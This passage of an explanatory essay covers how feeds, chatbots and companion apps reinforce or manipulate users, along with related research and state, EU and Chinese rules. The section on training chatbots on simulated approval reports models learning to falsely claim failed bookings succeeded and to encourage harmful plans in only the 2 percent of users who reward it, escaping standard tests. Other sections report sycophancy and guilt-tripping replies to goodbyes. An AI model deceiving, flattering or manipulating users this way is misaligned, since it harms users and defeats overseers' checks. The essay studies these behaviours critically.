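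About 36 percent of people resisted the steering. They tended to be nearly indifferent at the start, whereas the fixed points of more susceptible people were further from neutral. The correlation between the starting point and susceptibility was −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation in susceptibility. However, if the researchers measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point, part of this correlation could be a statistical artifact, because people with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time even without any intervention.

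George and colleagues propose auditing a product by calculating each user's fixed point and flagging anyone outside the normal range. This requires records of similar people whom nobody was steering, which may be hard to find for an app that has always used rewards. A user's fixed point might also move for harmless reasons, such as the user discovering that they really prefer one option.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose an app has 10,000 users and steers 100 of them. An audit that catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 575 people, of whom only 14 percent were steered. The audit therefore couldn't reliably identify which users the app had manipulated. The total number of flags could still be evidence against the company, because an app that steered no one would produce about 500 at the same error rate, and chance alone would rarely produce 75 more.

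A network that predicts choices well may not reveal what caused them. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) trained networks on simulated choices, and some were not given the rewards as input. Those networks still predicted choices better than simple rules such as repeating the last choice, so even a log without rewards is useful for prediction. But the researchers could not establish whether the networks had inferred the rewards or learned some other pattern. An auditor with a similar network might correctly predict that a user will stay with an option without knowing whether the company's rewards are the reason.

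A method that predicts who will be susceptible could also help a company choose whom to steer. An auditor could check for steering more directly by examining the rewards that users never collected. A log of choices and winnings omits these rewards, but the company's system has to record them if it works like the 2020 adversary. If the system assigns rewards to one option mainly when users are unlikely to choose it, the auditor can see the steering in those records without modeling how users think.

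## Feeds and chatbots optimized on their users' reactions

In the two-square experiments, researchers decided which square people should prefer, but companies that run feeds and chatbots often don't decide what their users should prefer. They train a system to get more clicks, longer viewing or more thumbs-up ratings, and the system may raise its score by changing its users, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

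### When changing the user pays

Suppose a feed shows a viewer two videos and is trained on the total number of clicks. The viewer clicks on cooking videos 60 percent of the time and on conspiracy videos 40 percent of the time. But seeing one conspiracy video makes the viewer curious and raises the chance of a click on the next conspiracy video to 90 percent.

| Videos shown | Expected clicks on the first | Expected clicks on the second | Total |
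|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Conspiracy, then conspiracy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The feed gets more clicks overall by showing conspiracy videos, even though the viewer initially preferred cooking videos. It gets 0.2 fewer clicks on the first video than it would with cooking videos, but 0.3 more on the second.

Over a longer period, a smaller change in the viewer is enough to make the switch worthwhile. With two videos, the viewer's chance of clicking on the second conspiracy video has to exceed 80 percent. With ten, the chance for the later videos only has to exceed about 62 percent, because the switch reduces expected clicks on the first video but increases them on the other nine.

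*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to find such incentives. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever those actions affect, and from there to the training signal. If a path runs from an action through the user's preferences to the signal, the system has an incentive to influence those preferences. In the example, the path runs from the first video through the viewer's curiosity to the second click. "Incentive" here means only that changing the preferences would raise the score, not that the software wants to change them.

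The argument assumes that the system can affect its users and that the effect carries over into later scores. If both are true, the incentive to change users follows from arithmetic, and its size depends on how easily people change. A deployed system may still not act on the incentive, since it may have too little data or training to find a strategy that raises its scores this way. Even if it does, users may not change much.

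### Removing or hiding the incentive

Making the system consider only the next click removes its incentive to change the viewer, but doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect. In the example, such a feed would compare click rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and show cooking. But if the viewer had clicked on conspiracy videos 65 percent of the time at the start, the same feed would have shown those and made the viewer more curious about them.

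Engineers can also let the system plan ahead but make it ignore its own effect on the user. The feed would then treat the viewer's tastes as fixed and predict 0.4 clicks from a second conspiracy video instead of 0.9, so showing cooking twice would score highest. Carroll and colleagues call this hiding the incentive, because changing the viewer's tastes would still get more clicks, but the system's model leaves that out. Engineers can instead remove the incentive by restricting what the system may show or by penalizing influence on the user. Here, a penalty of more than 0.1 clicks would be enough if someone could measure the change in the viewer's curiosity.

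These remedies have a drawback, because a system that ignores its effects on people also ignores the harm it does them. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simple model of boredom. A viewer's attention at each step is half their previous attention plus the quality of the last video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform halves the quality, watch time first falls to 1, then to 0.5 as attention declines to 1. A system that plans only one step ahead would predict losing half the watch time, but the eventual loss is three-quarters. In this model, planning further ahead would protect the viewer from bad videos.

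Some products are also meant to change their users. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of math exercises, which would be useless if they left students unchanged. A sensible rule therefore has to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest considering people's preferences about how their preferences form. For example, someone may be glad to acquire a taste for opera from a course, but not from an app that exploits their loneliness.

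A company can also unintentionally undo the remedy of training a feed only on immediate reactions. Suppose it trains twenty versions of a feed, each only to get the next click, and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month. A version that happens to make viewers more curious about conspiracy videos may get the most clicks. The company's choice would then favor a long-term effect on users, even though it trained each version only for the next click. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning can create this kind of pressure.

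### Evidence from feeds

Outsiders have found it hard to establish whether real feeds act on the incentive. The systems are mostly proprietary, and companies have little reason to publish proof that they manipulate people. Researchers also have to estimate how a user's tastes would have developed without the feed. It isn't obvious whether to compare the feed with a chronological one, a rival's or none at all, and each comparison could give a different answer.

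There is some suggestive evidence. Platforms have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, as one would expect if the systems had learned that such posts attract clicks. But Carroll and colleagues note that supply and demand may explain part of the pattern. A feed can also exploit people's existing taste for angry posts without changing it.

Curmei and colleagues note that theoretical models tend to predict strong polarization, but audits of real systems have not found effects that strong. One analysis found that recommended content was more varied than what people consumed on their own. Curmei and colleagues also found recommendations less directly linked to operant conditioning than to two other effects, in which people come to like what they see often and their enjoyment of something new tends to fade. The evidence that feeds reshape tastes in order to win later clicks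 is therefore weak, although researchers could have missed a moderate effect for lack of access.

### Training chatbots on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on the replies with especially good or bad ratings.

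Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds:

- Users who wanted to take drugs or steal rated the chatbot highly when it supported them, and it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. More of them went ahead, and their later ratings rose.
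- When users revealed a political opinion, it learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The advice about smoking is closest to the two-video example, because the chatbot changed what its simulated users did and then got better ratings. But the researchers had designed those users to enjoy the harmful choice, and acknowledge that this was unrealistic. In most of the other cases, the chatbot told users what they already wanted to hear.

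Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the simulated users in the therapy conversations susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13 percent chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the difference.

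The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

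These results also weaken the case for short horizons as a remedy. Most of the harmful behavior emerged in conversations of one or two turns. In exploratory tests with up to ten turns, the researchers saw no significant increase in harm, though training was unstable and a better method might produce one. If people immediately reward bad advice, a chatbot can learn to give it without planning ahead.

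The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when some ratings are exploitable, and the researchers found similar behavior in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. But no real person took part, so the experiment couldn't measure how often real users give exploitable ratings, and the models are old by current standards. The best evidence since then comes from a company that used its customers' ratings.

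### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions by April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

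OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI also said that the model's memory of a user can sometimes make flattery worse. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not present them as the only cause.

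OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and none of its checks before release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but a small share of users tried the new version and appeared to like it, and the company released it.

The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI. A model version labeled "HH" internally reportedly won the trial because users came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too flattering. If this is right, OpenAI made the same kind of choice as the company with twenty feeds. Choosing the version that brought people back would have favored longer-term effects on users, even if each thumbs-up had rewarded only a single reply.

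This is the best public evidence that optimizing a deployed chatbot on its users' reactions can make it worse for them. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot had learned to change people to get better ratings later, because people may have liked agreeable answers from the start.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret having been flattered. But it is the opposite of the short-horizon remedy, and a user who has grown dependent on a chatbot may also report being satisfied for years. Much also depends on what the company asks and whom, since people who quit in frustration may never answer the survey.

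Flattery extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average. These results show that flattery was widespread, but not that training on users' ratings caused it. Models may also learn it from human-written text or from paid raters who prefer agreement.

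### "Likes" as rewards

Users may or may not respond to what a system has learned to do. Social media allows an unusually large test of whether they respond, because a platform records both the reward ("likes") and the behavior that follows. The likes come from other people, but the platform provides the button and influences how many people see each post.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums. They treated posting as behavior driven by rewards, like a pigeon pecking for food, and tested whether people posted sooner when likes had been coming in faster. In theory, people miss more rewards by waiting when rewards are plentiful, but posting more often takes more effort, so they should shorten the gaps between posts until the extra effort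 outweighs the extra reward.

On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's estimated rate of likes was high. It was 8 percent shorter on forums for men's fashion, 16 percent shorter on those for women's fashion and 18 percent shorter on those for gardening. For about 70 percent of Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Likes seemed to make little difference for the rest.

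These records alone can't rule out other explanations. Someone on vacation may post more often and also have better pictures, which get more likes. To test for cause and effect, the researchers asked 176 people to post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The participants believed that other users were liking their posts, but the experimenters controlled the numbers. In one half of the session each post got 0 to 9 likes, and in the other half it got 10 to 19. People waited 10.9 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce. This suggests that likes can act as positive reinforcement, though the effect was modest and the session was short.

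Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, have since tested the idea on 2,696 Twitter users. They developed their analysis on one group, then preregistered it and repeated it on another. People tended to post again sooner after a post got more likes than their other recent posts. But a model that combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's usual pace, predicted the timing better than models of either process alone, and better than Lindström and colleagues' model.

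The most frequent posters relied more on habit, and in one version of the model they appeared to react less when a post got fewer likes than expected. Likes may help to build a routine that later depends on them less, which would fit psychologists' finding that behavior rewarded only occasionally tends to persist. But the study did not follow people from their first posts, so it can't show that likes created the habits. It gives evidence that likes affect when people post, but not that likes make people unhappy. It found no link between well-being and how much people relied on habit or how fast they learned from likes.

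### Flattery as reinforcement

A thumbs-up can make a chatbot more flattering, and the flattery can make its user more likely to confide in it. When both happen, the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's behavior. But most experiments have measured people's opinions and intentions, not whether they confide in the chatbot more often.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would consider them in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. After a supportive reply, people rated themselves as more in the right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined disputes and 25 percent in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively.

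People in the supportive groups also said they were 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions, but the researchers did not count actual visits. They compared flattery only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found depended on comparing flattery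 with criticism, though it doesn't contradict their results, because they asked somewhat different questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some talked every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while others had no chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. People with the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

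The reason seems to be that they felt understood. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people around them than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. The feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. A commercial chatbot with a memory might have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

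Because the researchers scheduled the conversations, they couldn't measure whether flattery brought people back. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

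*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change in behavior. Over three weeks, people with a flattering chatbot asked it subjective personal questions more and more often. Such questions also appeared to increase with balanced and challenging chatbots, though not statistically significantly, and a direct test found no difference between the three trends. People may simply have grown used to asking such questions, whatever the chatbot's style.

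There is good evidence that people enjoy flattery from a chatbot, and reasonable evidence that it can affect their judgment, at least compared with criticism. The evidence is weaker that flattery works as reinforcement by bringing people back more often. The most direct evidence is the reported result of OpenAI's trial, and the company has the data to test this far better than outside researchers can.

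### How users shape the system

One reply is that people, unlike pigeons in a box, can ignore a feed, change a chatbot's instructions, give it a thumbs-down or switch to a competitor. Dean and colleagues' model allows for this, since each user's behavior affects the system's next decision, and users can also stop taking part. A platform that bores or annoys people will lose them, which gives it a reason to treat them well.

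The OpenAI case partly supports this view. The company withdrew the update within days, after looking at user feedback and its own data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot's praise. Some were demoralized to learn that their confidence in their work rested on flattery. Others defended the supportive style, including people who used the chatbot as an accessible source of therapy. It would be patronizing to assume that none of them knew what was good for them.

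People can push back only against influence that they notice and dislike. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment. Complaints may also fail to reveal harm to a minority of users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, 98 percent of users got appropriate advice, and the other 2 percent got harmful advice and liked it. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2 percent of them would be 10 million.

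If dissatisfied users leave, a system that keeps learning from its users will learn increasingly from those who liked it as it was. The departures reduce the company's income but may make its ratings look better.

Companies could learn more by asking people what they want before the system has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform might ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, then take the answer into account. *LLMs as Oracles* gives some evidence that the wording of the question matters. When researchers asked only for an immediate preference, people favored a model's original replies over those of a retrained version. When the question also mentioned self-discovery, they chose the retrained version more often, although not significantly more than half the time. If someone asks for 30 minutes a day and then spends two hours, the company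 has two different signals, and it usually benefits more from the longer use.

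## Companion chatbots and the rules on rewarding users

Companies that make companion chatbots usually earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising when people keep talking to the chatbots. Some of these companies deliberately design rewards that bring people back, rather than leaving them to emerge from training. These rewards are much like the study app's points and streaks, but they come from a character who seems to care about the user.

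### Affection scores and streaks

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, an anime-style companion with an affection score, to its Grok app. Users reported that friendly or flirtatious messages raised the score, rude ones lowered it, and higher levels unlocked more revealing outfits and more sexual conversation. Replika and Character.ai have offered special messages and storylines or let users unlock rare responses, according to *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025).

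Suppose a user earns 5 points for a friendly message, loses 10 for a rude one, and unlocks a new outfit at 100. If these rules change the user's behavior as intended, awarding points is positive reinforcement for friendliness and deducting them is negative punishment for rudeness. The outfit comes after 20 friendly messages, which is a fixed-ratio schedule. If the language model instead awards a random 0 to 10 points for each friendly message, the average is still 5, but the outfit will usually take between 15 and 26 messages. This makes the schedule variable, although the user may hardly notice the difference.

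Dating games have used similar scores for decades, and an adult who enjoys watching one rise may just be playing a game. Users can also see the score, unlike the steering in the two-square experiments. But a lonely user may experience a falling score as rejection by someone they talk to every day, and the company decides how much attention the user must give to raise it again. There appears to be no public evidence on whether Ani's score makes people talk longer. xAI could find out by hiding the score from a random group of users.

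A streak adds a penalty for staying away, and a companion chatbot can add a social one. *SB 243* (2025), a California Legislature analysis for the Assembly, says that some chatbots send messages such as "I miss you" when a user goes quiet. If the user finds these messages unpleasant and they stop when the user returns, they may negatively reinforce returning. If the user enjoys them, they could instead reward staying away.

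### What chatbots reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which lets the software detect that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of chats, and in more than half of the longest conversations. Part of this difference may come from the search method, since the researchers searched whole conversations for words such as "goodbye" and a long conversation has more chances to contain one.

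They then tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o simulated the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a prewritten goodbye. The researchers ran this test 200 times per app, and two of them classified the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) |
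| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's main figure, 37 percent, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, would lower it to 31 percent.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user for an answer. Others hinted that the user would miss out on something. In 13 percent, the character tried to hold the user back, for example by "grabbing" their arm.

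Some of these replies may be less sinister than they look. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and someone who chooses to talk to a possessive vampire may want possessive replies. The audit can't show whether the companies wrote these tactics into their products or the models learned them from fiction or from training on users' reactions. But a companion can let people leave without using these tactics, as Flourish does.

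To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each person then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
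| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A promise of "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The increase in engagement of up to 14 times reported in the abstract is in the number of messages, from a baseline of about one for every four people. The largest increase in time was sixfold, or 82 seconds.

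People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while the other tactics provoked some people into angry replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that in three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people were also polite, even after the chatbot had role-played grabbing their arm. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies.

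The setting was artificial, since the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. Participants had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the experiment is probably weak evidence of how guilt affects someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, which suggests that curiosity, at least, doesn't require a relationship.

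The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, caused no measurable backlash in another experiment, so a company has little commercial reason to give it up. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea to stay and 74 after the grabbed arm. After the promise of one more thing it was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply. These were people's predictions about an imaginary app, though, and repeated empty promises might eventually annoy them too.

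It is less clear whether the replies train people. A reproach after a goodbye is punishment only if it makes the person say goodbye less often, and the researchers recorded just one goodbye per participant. Users might also learn to close the app silently, in which case the reproach would have punished saying goodbye but not leaving. Researchers could test this by varying the replies at random and following real users for several weeks.

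### Rebukes, refusals and ended conversations

Ordinary assistants also give social penalties, usually to discourage a request rather than to keep someone talking. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call these penalties sanctions, a term they define as words or actions that express social approval or disapproval (*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, 2024). A chatbot sanctions a user when it scolds them for asking how to bully a friend, and a plain refusal may feel like a sanction too.

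Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn what is acceptable partly from how others react, and that they could learn it from a machine's reactions as well. An artificial teacher, for instance, might correct a child who disrupts the class. If someone tests a companion with extremist jokes and it plays along instead of objecting, they may conclude that such jokes are normal. The researchers therefore suggest that companions should be willing to rebuke their users lightly, for example by pointing out that a remark could hurt people.

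This is plausible for a child with a teacher, but the paper offers no experiment showing that adults learn norms from a chatbot's disapproval. Leibo and colleagues note that users may see a chatbot as a company's representative and so be unlikely to copy its political attitudes. They also cite studies of social media in which people became more polarized after being shown opposing views. A chatbot's rebuke could similarly make a user angrier at whoever they think is behind it.

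Even if the rebukes work, someone has to choose the norms. Leibo and colleagues imagine a government that requires every chatbot to rebuke impolite speech, which they call "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy. They acknowledge the opposing view that elected governments may legitimately try to change norms, as governments did with smoking. They prefer that many communities and developers set and disclose the norms for their own chatbots. That would limit the power of any one company or government, but they admit it would also let an extremist forum run a chatbot that rewards extremism.

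A sanction in this sense may not work as punishment in the behavior analyst's sense. Suppose a user asks an assistant for insults about a colleague ten times a week, the assistant starts refusing with a rebuke, and the requests fall to two a week. The rebuke may have worked as punishment, but the requests may also have faded because they no longer produced insults, which is extinction, or because the user switched to another chatbot. A company could separate the first two explanations by giving some users a neutral refusal and others a refusal with a rebuke. If requests fell further in the rebuked group, the rebuke would be the likely cause.

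Inconsistent refusals could reinforce the behavior they are meant to stop. If an assistant grants one rephrased request in ten, a user who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The assistant then rewards persistence on something very close to a variable-ratio schedule.

A stronger sanction is to end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic let some versions of its assistant Claude do this in rare cases of persistent abuse, after attempts to redirect the user had failed. Anthropic added the feature mainly as a precaution in case the model has welfare that matters, not to train users. It instructed Claude not to use the feature when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others.

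The feature could still work as negative punishment if users became less abusive after losing a conversation. But they can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they lose little. A user trying to provoke a reaction might enjoy getting one. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published data on whether users who lose a conversation behave differently in the next one.

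### California's dropped rule on unpredictable rewards

The most direct attempt to regulate a chatbot's reward schedule was a clause in a California bill, SB 243. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill on January 30, 2025, citing a Florida teenager who had died by suicide after becoming attached to a companion chatbot. The clause required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding minors "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Companies also had to try to keep the chatbots from urging minors to use them more or reply more often.

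CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which reproduces each version of the bill, shows how the clause changed. By March 28, it protected all users, not just minors. It was still in the bill in July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) described the bill's aim as preventing engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. On September 4, legislators removed the whole clause. The Assembly passed the bill six days later, 59 to 1, and the governor signed it on October 13. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains no rule on rewards.

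Nobody seems to have given a public reason for dropping this clause. Senator Josh Becker, a joint author of the bill, said the amended version avoided requirements that were technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing", but he was defending the bill as a whole. The Assembly's analysis of the September version lists several amendments without mentioning the rewards. Even the Tech Oversight Project, which withdrew its support because the amendments had weakened the bill, left the clause out of its four main complaints, which were weaker protections for minors, new exemptions, the loss of independent audits and a delay in reporting.

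The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the clearest recorded objection. It argued that the clause restricted speech, so the state would need a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify preventing adults from using chatbots this way. TechNet, a trade group, focused on other matters, such as the broad definition of a companion chatbot and users' right to sue.

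The free-speech objection is stronger against the clause's ban on encouraging more use than against its ban on unpredictable rewards. Banning encouragement could cover a companion that reminds someone to do their physiotherapy exercises every day. The ban on unpredictable rewards is narrower, and if it applied only to points and unlockable items for minors, it would interfere much less with what a chatbot may say.

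The first half also had a problem, because it covered only unpredictable rewards. It describes variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules almost exactly, and another committee analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, paraphrased it as a ban on a "variable reinforcement schedule". It would have prohibited an affection score that awards a random number of points for each friendly message, but not one that always awards 5. Predictable rewards also kept people choosing the target in the two-square task, so companies could have responded by making their rewards regular without making them much less effective.

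The bill also didn't define a reward. Even an ordinary compliment from a language model arrives unpredictably. The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots* describes the earlier versions as a ban on reward systems such as unlockable content. If that was the intent, it would have been better to name unlockable content in the bill.

The law California adopted mostly concerns disclosure and specific harms. Companies must have a protocol to keep their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled. For users they know to be minors, companies must also take reasonable measures against sexual images and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

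None of these rules would cover an affection score. The break reminder might interrupt a very long session, but Character.ai's average user spent about two hours a day on the app, according to the Assembly's analysis. Such a user would never see the reminder, even if they spent those two hours in one sitting.

### Newer state laws

Washington and Oregon went further in March 2026, with laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes them as a new generation of rules that also cover engagement optimization and design. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law is not enough, because California lacks the other two states' prohibitions on manipulative engagement techniques.

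Washington's rule applies when a company knows that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot at minors. An earlier version of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, describes the banned techniques as those that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives examples from the law, including romantic bonds and requests for gifts or purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to continue the relationship. The law also lists simulated distress or guilt when a minor tries to leave, which would cover several of the replies De Freitas and colleagues studied.

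An affection score like Ani's would probably fall under the Washington rule if the user were a minor, because it measures the progress of a simulated romance. A friendship score that didn't involve purchases would be a harder case. The rule depends mainly on the kind of relationship the chatbot builds, so a company couldn't avoid it by giving rewards on a regular schedule.

New York followed on October 28, 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. One of these is pretending to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). Giving a child an affection score would be difficult without breaking that rule, since a character that displays its growing affection for a child is presumably pretending to be a friend.

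The New York law also tries to prevent companies from avoiding their duties by not knowing which users are children. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must check users' ages with several methods, at least one of which does not rely on a government ID, and then delete the data. The state attorney general can seek damages or ask a court to shut down the chatbot. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. However, age checks also burden adults, who must prove their age before having a private conversation.

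New California legislation from September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The state had dropped independent audits from SB 243 a year earlier. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new measures also limit chatbot sessions. The duty to assess risks could cover an affection score if the developer or auditor considers it dangerous to children, but much would depend on the auditor. A limit on sessions would reduce the number of rewards a child can collect, and no one would have to decide which rewards are manipulative.

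These laws have support from both parties. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho and Nebraska have passed their own. States can also use older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Congress has done little by comparison. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement, but the orders don't ban any technique.

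### Europe and China

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. For the main ban to apply to an AI system:

1. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
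3. People must make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A single reply that keeps someone online for another 82 seconds wouldn't meet the last condition. An affection score might meet it if it led a user to spend their savings or give up sleeping, but a regulator would have to show that the score caused this. For children, the European Commission's guidelines come much closer to California's dropped clause. Their examples of prohibited systems include a game that uses AI to give children personalized, unpredictable rewards and so encourages compulsive play.

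The European ban can apply even if no one intended the harm. The guidelines say it can cover a chatbot that learns manipulative tactics in training, though they make allowance for companies that took proper steps to prevent the manipulation.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. Emotional companions would also have to let users leave easily and stop promptly when a user asks to end the conversation. The first rule concerns the company's intention, which is hard to prove without internal documents. The second is much easier to check, because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and examine its replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

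| Rule | What it mainly regulates | Whom it protects | Would it reach an affection score? |
|---|---|---|---|
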